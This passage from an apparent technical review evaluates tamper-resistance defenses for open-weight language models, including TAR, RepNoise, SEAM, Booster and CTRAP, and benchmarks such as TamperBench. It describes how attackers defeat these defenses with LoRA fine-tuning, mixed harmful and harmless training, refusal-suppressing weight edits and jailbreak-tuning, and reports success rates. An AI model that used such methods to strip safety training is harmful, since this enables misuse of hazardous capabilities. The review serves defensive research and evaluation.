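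The RepNoise paper claimed resistance only to harmful data similar to the method's own training data, so these attacks fall partly outside its stated scope. However, they contradict its explanation of how the method works. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes RepNoise by its aim of eliminating usable harmful information from the representations.

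For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the text it was supposed to remember, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy largely returned. That text was also about biology, and a language model had separated it from the hazardous text, so it may still have contained some relevant facts. But under some settings, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's accuracy on questions about chemical weapons and computer security. The biology text could hardly have taught it those subjects, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

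Some harmless fine-tuning left the safeguard in place. In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR model on economics, and its economics score rose from 56.7% to 64.2% while WMDP-Bio stayed at 24.0%. In the ICLR version, which used a retrained model, WMDP-Bio rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. These results are encouraging for customers who want to adapt the model to economics, but they don't show that the hazardous knowledge is gone, because fine-tuning on other data brought it back.

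The safeguard on TAR's first released model could be bypassed without fine-tuning. In the standard WMDP test, the tester gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability of coming next. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format. The model then answered in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers work out which option each answer chose. Accuracy exceeded 45% whether GPT-4o or people judged the answers, compared with about 25% in the standard test. Adding the usual start-of-text marker to the standard test raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

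The TAR team found that the data meant to preserve the model's general abilities contained a significant amount of the material the model was supposed to forget, so training on that data had counteracted the forgetting. They removed the material and trained a second model with the same method. It scored between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues compared. The reruns, the altered attacks and the recovery from biology text described above all used this second model.

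### What the safeguard cost

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and described the loss as modest. Qi and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on the second TAR model, using two prompt formats and reporting whichever gave the better result.

| Test | Llama 3 without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
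| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank four letters, but GSM8K requires it to write out a solution, and TAR's output was often nonsense. One reply to a word problem about ducks begins with a few relevant words, then breaks down into fragments of code and several languages. The last two rows show that, as another side effect, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests in general, possibly because the new training had partly overwritten its refusal training.

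Cleaning the training data closed the gap in the safeguard, but it also made the second TAR model much worse at answering ordinary questions about biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. The model often replied with gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for another language model to predict. The average was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

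Few developers would release a model with these scores. The scores also affect how the resistance figures should be read, since a model overwritten with noise would resist tampering too. TAR's designers could trade some protection for ability. In their tests, giving the simulated attacks a quarter of the weight in training raised the MMLU-based score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised average WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. They did not report how that version did on tests that require written answers.

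### How an average hides a failure

The preprint had reported that LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, defeated TAR. But only 2 of the 28 test attacks used LoRA, and the main results table gave the average over all 28.

Invented scores show how much this matters. Suppose that an undefended model scores 70%, that 26 attacks on the protected model leave it at 25%, and that the two LoRA attacks bring it to 65%. Then

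$$\text{mean} = \frac{26 \times 25 + 2 \times 65}{28} \approx 27.9\%, \qquad \text{worst case} = 65\%$$

The mean suggests that the knowledge is almost completely inaccessible. An attacker who uses LoRA gets nearly all of it.

The mean also depends on which attacks the tester chose. Adding 28 more variations of an attack that fails would lower the mean to 26.4% without any change to the model. Averaging the two methods instead, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, would give 45%. The worst case is 65% each time. In the preprint, 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same text with different settings, so Qi and colleagues object to treating the 28 attacks as separate adversaries.

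The ICLR version gives a score for each of the 26 attacks. Eighteen left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 30% or lower, and the other eight ended between 43% and 68%. The two LoRA attacks reached 68% and 62%, against 70.5% for the undefended model. Each score is an average of three runs, so the best single run may have scored higher. Tamirisa and colleagues write that accuracy was near chance for "nearly all attacks", which overstates a result of 18 out of 26.

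The LoRA result should also have cast doubt on the other attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA makes, because LoRA's added matrices can be merged into the original weights. The best ordinary attack must therefore be at least as good as the best LoRA attack. Yet with the same text, number of steps and learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning reached 25% and LoRA reached 68%, so the ordinary attack missed changes to the weights that would have worked better. Athalye and colleagues applied the same reasoning to images in 2018, treating a more restricted attack's better result as a sign that the less restricted attack had failed.

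A claim about resistance to attackers should be based on the worst result across attacks and random seeds, as Qi and colleagues recommend. An average can still suit a claim about accidental tampering.

### The narrower claim

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. They corrected the seeding problem, cut the standard test to 500 steps, dropped the two attacks of 5,000 steps, and ran every remaining attack three times. They report that TAR's resistance held consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, whatever the order of the data. They also stress that they had trained TAR against attacks of only 64 steps, so its resistance had generalized to much longer ones. In the abstract, they now conclude that progress on tamper resistance "is possible", whereas in the preprint they had called tamper resistance "a tractable problem".

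The 1,000-step reruns by Qi and colleagues refute the preprint's claim but don't directly test the new one. The LoRA attacks in the ICLR version do test it directly, because they took 500 steps, and they restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The evidence indicates that TAR resists many kinds of ordinary fine-tuning for 500 steps but does not resist LoRA.

The team hopes that future work can easily fix this, and it has some reason to. An earlier version of TAR failed against an attack that combined hazardous and harmless text. After the team added a short version of that attack to the training, average WMDP-Bio accuracy under all 28 attacks in the preprint fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. But the team had to know about the attack to train against it. Once the developer releases the weights, an attacker can try attacks that the training left out.

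## Fine-tuning defenses against attackers who know the defense

TAR's simulated attacks were a guess about what attackers would do, and every defense against malicious fine-tuning relies on a similar guess. Zloczower and colleagues classified fifteen defenses by these guesses and attacked six of the defenses. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) attacked TAR and a newer defense, SEAM, without fine-tuning the defended models.

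An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defender can try to prevent either. Twelve of the fifteen defenses use what Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which tries to keep the model in a state where training on harmful answers makes no progress. The other three use self-destruction, which lets that training succeed but tries to make it ruin the model's ordinary abilities.

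### Anchoring: Booster and Vaccine

During safety training, Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the progress that the step makes. With $g$ for the gradient of the harmful loss, the model minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\Big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\Big(\theta - \alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss after a step of length $\alpha$. For a short step, that drop is about $\alpha\lVert g\rVert$, so Booster in effect trains the model to have a small harmful gradient. A small gradient gives the attacker little to follow at first, but harmful weights may still be close, just as adversarial images were still close to the original images when defensive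 distillation made the gradients vanish.

Vaccine is closer to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with the disturbance moved from the image to the inside of the network:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta,\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a shift in the model's internal representations, and $\rho$ is the largest shift the defender prepares for. Harmful fine-tuning shifts these representations, so a model that still refuses under every shift up to $\rho$ should withstand fine-tuning that shifts them no further.

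### Self-destruction: CTRAP and SEAM

CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but it asks for a different result afterwards:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

$L_{\text{collapse}}$ is low when the model responds to ordinary conversation with only a fixed error token. The released model works normally, but a step toward harmful answers should also move it toward this collapse.

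Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, proposed SEAM, which ties the two kinds of training together without simulating an attack. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM minimizes

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} + a\,L_{\text{refuse}} + b\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The first term raises the harmful loss at the start, so that an attacker needs more steps. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are exactly opposed, so minimizing it pushes them apart. (Calculating how this term depends on the weights would require second derivatives, which are too costly for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at nearby weights.)

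Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine between them is −0.5, and the attacker takes a step with learning rate 0.1. The harmful loss falls by about $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The harmless loss rises by about $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so each such step makes the model more harmful and less capable.

Zloczower and colleagues group the fifteen defenses by four kinds of loss. One method combines two kinds, so the boundaries are rough, but the grouping makes it easy to see what they tested.

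| Kind of loss | What the defender prepares for | Examples | Attacked by Zloczower and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over small changes | Changes to weights or representations up to a set size | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | All three |
| Removal of information | Training that relies on the harmful representations the model had before the defense | RepNoise | No |
| Simulated attack | One or more steps of harmful training | Booster, CTRAP, TAR | Booster and CTRAP |
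| Coupling | Training that lowers the harmful loss and damages ordinary ability as it goes | SEAM, SDD | SDD |

VAA trains a model under small changes to its weights and emphasizes the safety examples the model handles worst. SAM-unlearning does something similar for unlearning. SDD trains a model to respond to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this behavior also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

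### How SEAM did in its own tests

Wang and colleagues claimed that SEAM leaves an attacker in a "no-win situation", where a weak attack doesn't make the model harmful and a strong one destroys it. Their main tests on Llama-2-7B support this. SEAM lowered the model's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by less than one percentage point, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples at five learning rates and repeated each attack 20 times with different seeds, which is far better practice than the single runs behind RepNoise's original results.

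The undefended model's average harmfulness score ranged from 47.3% after the weakest attack to 79.5% after the strongest. With SEAM, the average never exceeded 5.5%. The defended model's average accuracy fell from about 51% before the attack to 26.6% after the strongest one, and its answers turned into strings of commas and short words. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's abilities, so that term does seem to cause the collapse.

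The collapse deters attackers less than it might seem to. Wang and colleagues report that the ruined model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker has no reason to restore it, since they can start again from the original download with a weaker attack. The defense holds only if no attack of intermediate strength produces a model that is harmful and still works.

The paper sets a line for this: it counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its average accuracy is above 30%. No attack in the main tests crossed the line, but three results elsewhere in the paper did:

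- Llama-2-7B, attacked with kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on: harmfulness 11.7%, accuracy 49.7%.
- A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters: harmfulness 12.6%, accuracy 35.5%.
- A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters: harmfulness 17.5%, accuracy 40.4%.

The undefended models scored 27.1%, 78.0% and 77.4% under the same attacks, so SEAM still helped a lot. But the claim that every attack either fails or destroys the model is too strong, even by the designers' own figures.

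### An attacker who wants both

CTRAP and SEAM prepare for an attacker who follows the harmful gradient alone. An attacker who wants a useful model has no reason to do that, and can train on harmful and harmless examples together:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta') + w\,L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta')$$

This is the weight attack from the beginning of the report, but the requirement that the model stay useful is now a term in the loss. With $w = 1$ in the SEAM example, the attacker descends along the sum of the two gradients, and each loss falls by about $0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.05$. The harmful loss falls half as fast as before, so the coupling slows the attacker, but it stops the attack completely only if the gradients are exactly opposed.

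Wang and colleagues tested attacks that combined harmful and harmless text. In one, they added a harmless term with a weight of up to 0.2, and SEAM's harmfulness score rose from 3.1% to 9.4%, with accuracy at 44.6%. In another, they mixed harmful examples into harmless data, up to 20% of the total, and the score reached 9.5% with accuracy almost unchanged. Both scores were just below the paper's 10% threshold, and each was recorded at the largest value tested.

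The two tests also skip the more even balances between them. With the cosine of −0.5 used above, a weight of 0.2 is too small to stop the harmless loss from rising, and a mixture that is 80% harmless makes the *harmful* loss rise. Only a more even balance lowers both losses. The two tests are therefore weak evidence that SEAM would withstand such a balance, although the arithmetic doesn't prove that it would fail, because a real model's gradients change direction as it trains. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that preserve the model's capabilities to future work.

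In the first version of their study, from May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues ran an attack that aimed both to make models harmful and to preserve their utility. It raised the rate of harmful responses by 20 to 74 percentage points and left utility mostly intact. They took this as evidence that the defenses share the mistaken assumption that an attacker optimizes for harm alone.

However, the figures don't isolate the effect of that mistake. The same version also reran each defense's original attack on common data, and SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning already failed in those reruns, with rises of 0.44 to 0.79. The attack with two aims made the clearest difference for CTRAP, where the original attack had added at most 0.075, and for Vaccine on two of three models.

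Even for those two, the amount of harmful data had also changed. The original attacks on Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and VAA already used mostly harmless data, with one harmful example in ten. For CTRAP, that meant about 50 harmful examples, while the new attack used 10,000. The new attack could have succeeded because of the second aim or because it had 200 times as much harmful data. A fair comparison would have required training on the same 10,000 harmful examples alone.

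### Protection close to the released weights

The current version of the study drops the second aim and makes a simpler argument. Each defense protects the model near its released weights or along the path of a short simulated attack, but nothing enforces that protection after release, so an attacker who keeps training can leave the protected region.

The attacker starts from the released model's weights and changes them step by step to reduce the harmful loss. An anchoring defense such as Booster tries to make that loss nearly flat around the released weights, so that each step is short. But the defense flattens the loss only near the starting point, and weights with low harmful loss may still lie outside that region.

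This can mislead a tester. Suppose the plateau extends 1 unit from the start with a slope of 0.01, and the slope beyond it is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step on the plateau covers $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ units, so the attacker needs 1,000 steps to reach the edge. A tester who stops after 500 steps sees that the harmful loss has fallen by only 0.005 and concludes that the attack failed. Past the edge, each step lowers the loss by 0.1, so 20 more steps lower it by 2. Attackers normally use training software that rescales small gradients, which can make the crossing much faster.

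Self-destructive defenses have the same limit. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients on harmful and harmless data oppose each other at the trained weights. Once an attacker moves the weights, the gradients change and may no longer be opposed.

This argument shows how protection can run out, but not that every protected region has a harmful and useful model within reach, or how much training it would take to get there. In the first version, Zloczower and colleagues went further and suggested that an attacker can always unlock a capability that remains in the model. This conjecture is almost trivially true for an attacker with an unlimited budget, but nobody has proved it for a limited one.

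### The same attack for longer

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied the six defenses to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model only on harmful answers, making three passes through 9,000 examples, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness 21 times in each run with the StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way.

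The attack made no use of how any defense worked. An adaptive attacker could presumably do at least as well.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes through the data, and the undefended model ended at 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference. When Llama 2 was defended with Vaccine, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

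These results partly answer the question that the first version left open. Defenses including Vaccine and CTRAP can fail against an attacker who optimizes only for harm, given enough data and time. The second aim may make the resulting model more useful, but an attacker often doesn't need it.

"All 72" counts any increase in harmfulness, however small, though, and the smallest was only 0.022. With VAA on Zephyr, harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate, so the defense held for as long as the test lasted. But the defended Zephyr was less accurate from the start, at 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the ordinary model, and it ended at 37.8% under the strongest attack. On another model, Qwen3, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness to 0.363 at its peak but cut accuracy from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to guessing, so an attacker would have little use for the model. The collapse was only partial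 with CTRAP on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

The runs fit the locality argument only loosely. In most of them, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. If the defenses had created wide plateaus, the rise should have come later. Zloczower and colleagues call the plateau a possible mechanism and say they haven't established it for every anchoring method. They also didn't map the loss around the models they attacked. The experiment still establishes that resistance measured early in an attack often disappears later. Carlini and colleagues put the doubling test in their 2019 checklist to catch the same problem.

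The study has several limitations. Each run used a single seed. The researchers trained the defended models themselves, mostly with the designers' code, so some of the weakness could come from their versions of the defenses. That risk is greatest for SAM-unlearning, which its designers built to remove knowledge of biology and the researchers adapted to protect refusals. Qi and colleagues had avoided this problem by attacking the models that the RepNoise and TAR teams released. The locality argument also applies to RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, but none of them is among the six defenses the study tested.

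### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place, so Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get past the refusals without fine-tuning. They tried two known methods on models protected with SEAM or TAR. One edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal, and the other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer.

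Editing the weights was usually the stronger attack. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer on three test sets.

| Test questions | Model | No attack | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 97% |
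| | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 33% |

These figures depend heavily on how Kuo and colleagues counted. They made 96 versions of the edit and counted the attack as successful on a question if *any* version produced a harmful answer. A single version chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of BeaverTails questions against SEAM and 5% against TAR, which is also TAR's rate with no attack. With 20 random versions, the rates were 39% for SEAM and 19% for TAR.

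Counting the best of 96 attempts is fair only if the attacker can recognize the right answer among them, which is doubtful for a novice asking a technical question. Using 96 attempts also gives the automated judge 96 chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless answers, and its mistakes were independent, then $1 - 0.997^{96}$, or about 25%, of questions would appear broken even if no attack succeeded. The 0.3% rate is invented, and mistakes on the same question are probably not independent, but TAR's 26% is still much weaker evidence of a successful attack than SEAM's 73%.

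The paper's figures are also inconsistent. An appendix on the number of versions repeats the full attack's results. Its figures for SEAM on the 8-billion-parameter model match the main ones, but for TAR it gives 68% on AdvBench instead of 62%, and 77% on HarmBench instead of 33%. The HarmBench difference is large enough to change the conclusion, since 33% is barely above TAR's rate without an attack. For the smallest SEAM model, the paper gives three different success rates on BeaverTails (38%, 23% and 43%).

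In another experiment in the same paper, which used a different judge and a separate set of BeaverTails questions, editing the weights succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. TAR's advantage also varies with the underlying model. On a small Gemma model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against TAR and 80% against SEAM, but on a small Qwen model it succeeded more often against TAR (26%) than against SEAM (16%). Both defenses seem able to fail against this kind of attack, and TAR usually seems to resist it better, though the size of its advantage is still uncertain.

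TAR's resistance had drawbacks here too. The TAR model scored 47.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. With no attack, it answered 29% of the HarmBench questions harmfully, four times the undefended model's rate. Qi and colleagues had noticed the same side effect in the released TAR model.

These results don't refute the claims made for SEAM and TAR, because both assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model. The TAR models tested were also the version meant to protect refusals, so the results don't apply to the version that unlearns hazardous biology.

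Kuo and colleagues ran one fine-tuning attack, using data that was 10% harmful. It succeeded 76.6% of the time against the undefended model, 73.4% against SEAM and 50.4% against TAR. The SEAM figure is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where mixtures with up to 20% harmful data left the harmfulness score below 10%. But Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on different data and a newer model, and they used a different judge. They also trained TAR against attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original. The disagreement over SEAM could come from the defense, the retraining or the measurement. Testing the SEAM team's own models would help distinguish these explanations.

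### Adding the new attacks to the training

Kuo and colleagues also tried training models to resist the weight edit. Their method, ART, simulates the edit during training and raises the edited model's harmful loss. On its own, ART cut the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it reduced the success rate to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. That was the best balance in their comparison, but both attacks still succeeded often. The edit used in these tests was also the one ART had trained against.

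*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes a similar approach with PATCHER, a defense that applies simulated attacks to the model during training. Its designers varied the number of fine-tuning steps in their tests and tried four categories of adaptive attack, including changed training settings and changed losses. These tests come much closer to what Zloczower and colleagues ask for than the fixed attacks in most earlier papers. However, SEAM's designers had also tested several adaptive attacks, but not the balanced mixture of harmful and harmless training.

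## TamperBench: 21 models under the same searched attacks

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of ways to make open-weight models resist tampering, but nobody could say with much confidence which worked best. The evaluations of TAR and Vaccine, for example, had no test of harmfulness in common. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that papers across the field typically use different models, datasets and methods, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

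Evaluations also measured resistance in different units. Casper and colleagues note that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful *examples*, while outside testers have found that the best defenses last only several hundred *steps*. One step can use many examples, so these figures may be closer than they look. At eight examples per step, 500 steps cover 4,000 examples. When Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison, they give both figures in steps, which makes the gap seem larger.

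TamperBench (Hossain et al., KDD 2026) applies the same attacks and measurements to every model. It resembles AutoAttack, the standard attack suite for image classifiers, but also searches for good attack settings for each model.

### Nine kinds of tampering

Sixteen of the 21 models are ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. The other five are versions of Llama 3 8B that the developers of TAR and four other defenses had protected and released.

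Two of the nine attacks represent accidental tampering. They fine-tune the model on harmless text, one with LoRA and the other by changing all the weights. Two more use the same methods with harmful questions and answers, and a fifth uses a French translation of the harmful data. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds fixed wording to the harmful requests so the model learns to comply when it sees that wording. The last leaves the weights unchanged and feeds the model optimized numbers in place of words.

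For each model and each of the eight attacks that involve training, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. That comes to 6,720 attempts. Hossain and colleagues didn't search the settings of the remaining attack because one run takes seven or eight times as much compute as fine-tuning, so its results may understate what it can do.

The score for each pair comes from the most harmful of the 40 models that is still useful:

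$$\max_{i\le 40}\; H(\theta_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad U(\theta_i)\ge 0.9\,U(\theta_0)$$

$\theta_0$ is the model before the attack, and $\theta_i$ is the model after attempt $i$. $H$ is the StrongREJECT score, and $U$ is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. A model's worst case is its highest score under any of the nine attacks.

### Why the utility rule matters

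Without the rule, the search can favor attacks that damage the model's general abilities. Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before tampering. When Hossain and colleagues picked the most harmful result of full fine-tuning and ignored utility, the model answered 18% correctly, not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, even though instructions like that can be wrong. The rule excludes this model because it requires accuracy of at least about 53%.

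Measurements of harmfulness and MMLU-Pro accuracy can't replace each other, because changes in the two had a rank correlation of only −0.39 across 48 combinations of model and attack.

The rule is imprecise because Hossain and colleagues measured utility on only 140 questions. On a sample of that size, a model whose true accuracy is 59% would typically score about 4 points too high or too low, and the permitted drop is only about 6 points. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but the rule probably still misclassifies a few models by chance.

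MMLU-Pro is also a stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the programming tests usually fell too. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores, so someone worried about biological misuse would need to measure those skills directly.

The 10% limit is a judgment call, and it affects the results. In an early version of the study, raising it to 20% noticeably increased the harmfulness of several models, including Triplet, a defended Llama that groups the internal representations of harmful requests together so that the model can't answer them in detail. If breaking a defense lowers the model's ability by 15%, the defense will look strong under the 10% limit but weak under the 20% limit.

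### No model held

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues also attacked models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them no safer. The smallest models scored a little lower only because they gave worse answers. Under malicious attacks, the Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters averaged 0.76 and 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time).

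TAR did best of the released defenses on refusals. After malicious tampering, it still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama 3, and its worst case was 0.12 lower. The other four defended models refused about as often as the undefended one.

But TAR's MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss was due to formatting, since 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't give an answer letter. A grader that accepted answers in words raised the score to 24%, which is still very low. The utility rule doesn't account for this loss because it compares each tampered model with the same model before the attack, so an attacker on TAR only has to keep accuracy above about 16%.

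A University of Waterloo press release from August 2026, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models. That description hardly fits five of them, which are research versions of one Llama model. In the same release, Hossain says more carefully that today's defenses don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe once anyone can modify it. The results support that statement, but they don't show that a better defense is impossible.

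### How the ranking changed

Hossain and colleagues called Triplet "often the most robust" defense in an abstract published at ICLR 2026, but the KDD version omits that claim. In the early version, Triplet lowered the average score under malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01, so its lead depended on averaging over attacks that an attacker could skip.

The team strengthened several attacks between the versions. It raised the number of examples in the harmful LoRA attack from 64 to 1,350 and the harmful share of the jailbreak-tuning data from 2% to 100%. The 2% share had simulated an attacker who had to hide the harmful data from a company's filters. TAR's worst-case advantage shrank from 0.21 to 0.12. Triplet's average advantage is only 0.06 in the KDD appendix, as scored by one of the two automated judges. The change of judge may explain some of that difference,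 but the stronger attacks are the more likely cause.

The published scores are best read as minimums, because a better search would probably find stronger attacks. In the early version, harmful LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models. As in TAR's original tests, this means that the search was missing stronger forms of full fine-tuning. The search also optimizes only for harmfulness and applies the utility rule afterwards, so it can waste many of its 40 attempts on models too damaged to pass.

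### Seven defenses rebuilt from their papers

Hossain and colleagues also reimplemented seven defenses, which let them apply the defenses to other models. Most of these versions failed under the full suite. Whether the failures reflect weaknesses in the methods themselves depends partly on how well each version worked in an easier check. Scores in the table are StrongREJECT scores after an attack unless otherwise noted.

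| Defense | What it does | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Shrinks the gain from a simulated harmful step | 0.18 without it, 0.03 with it |
| CRL | Trains representations in the same way as Triplet | success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | 0.58 without it, 0.37 with it |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only the neurons that matter for safety | no benefit found, even with the designers' code |
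| SDD | Answers harmful requests with irrelevant text | roughly matched the original results |
| T-Vaccine | Applies Vaccine to selected layers | 7% harmful answers, against 15% in the original paper |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | 0.760 without it, 0.717 with it |

The rebuilt TAR barely helped even in its own check, so its failure in the full suite is weak evidence about the method. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama 3 models from about 40% to about 8%, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary training on CTRL's data did similar damage, so the training data or settings are probably at fault in that case. T-Vaccine's designers measured ability only after further fine-tuning, so they could easily have missed the problem.

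### Booster against a weaker attack

A defense that fails a hard test can still offer some protection, so Hossain and colleagues tried a deliberately weakened attack on Qwen3-8B. The undefended model scored 0.56 after the attack, and a tuned version of Booster cut that to 0.07.

This large effect suggests that it is unfair to defenses to tune every attack but leave the defenses at their default settings. But the tuning also favored Booster. The team chose the attack's settings on the undefended model, kept them fixed, and tried 30 versions of the defense to find the one that lowered the score most. A developer can't adjust a defense to an attack this way after a real release. A different attack of the same strength would probably score above 0.07, and testing the chosen version against one would show by how much.

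The value of such a limited claim depends on how much it costs to get past the defense. Resistance to a weak attack may be enough against careless customers, or people who copy a simple recipe and give up when it fails, but it is worth much less against someone who will try 40 settings. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether getting the training data is a serious obstacle. If a successful attack costs only $20 more than the weakened one, Booster adds very little security. A developer who wants credit for a limited defense should publish how much it costs to break it.

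### TamperTest: measuring along the way

TamperBench scores the final model each attack produces. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this leaves out how long a model resists the attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if they end up the same. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps.

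Their measure of safety at step $t$, $S(t)$, is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets *wrong*. Capability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance score is the product of the two, so a model can't make up for lost ability by being very safe, or the reverse. The tamper resistance integral adds up the scores over the whole attack:

$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

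(The paper leaves out the $1/T$, but all its reported values are below 1, so it must have divided by the length of the attack, $T$.)

Suppose two models each start with a product of 0.45, which drops to 0.21 when the safeguard fails. If the safeguard fails at step 400 of 500, the integral is $(400\times0.45+100\times0.21)/500\approx0.40$. If it fails at step 50, the integral is about 0.23. A test at the end of the attack would give both models 0.21.

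TAR scored lowest of the eleven, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average safety was 0.917, equivalent to answering only 8.3% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A model that had only lost its knowledge of biology would get about 25%. The TAR model was probably failing to give usable answers, as it often did in TamperBench, and the formula counts that as safety. The overall score is still low because the formula multiplies safety by capability, which averaged 0.144.

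The differences near the middle of the ranking are too small to trust. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while the slightly newer Llama 3.1, with no defense, scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times that gap. The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has no special defense against tampering. The integral is most useful for comparing a defended model with the same model undefended.

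It also measures delay more than security. In the example above, an attacker ends up with the same model from either starting point, and the extra 350 steps matter only if they are expensive. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only full fine-tuning at a single learning rate, so their test couldn't have revealed TAR's weakness to LoRA.

### What a fixed suite leaves out

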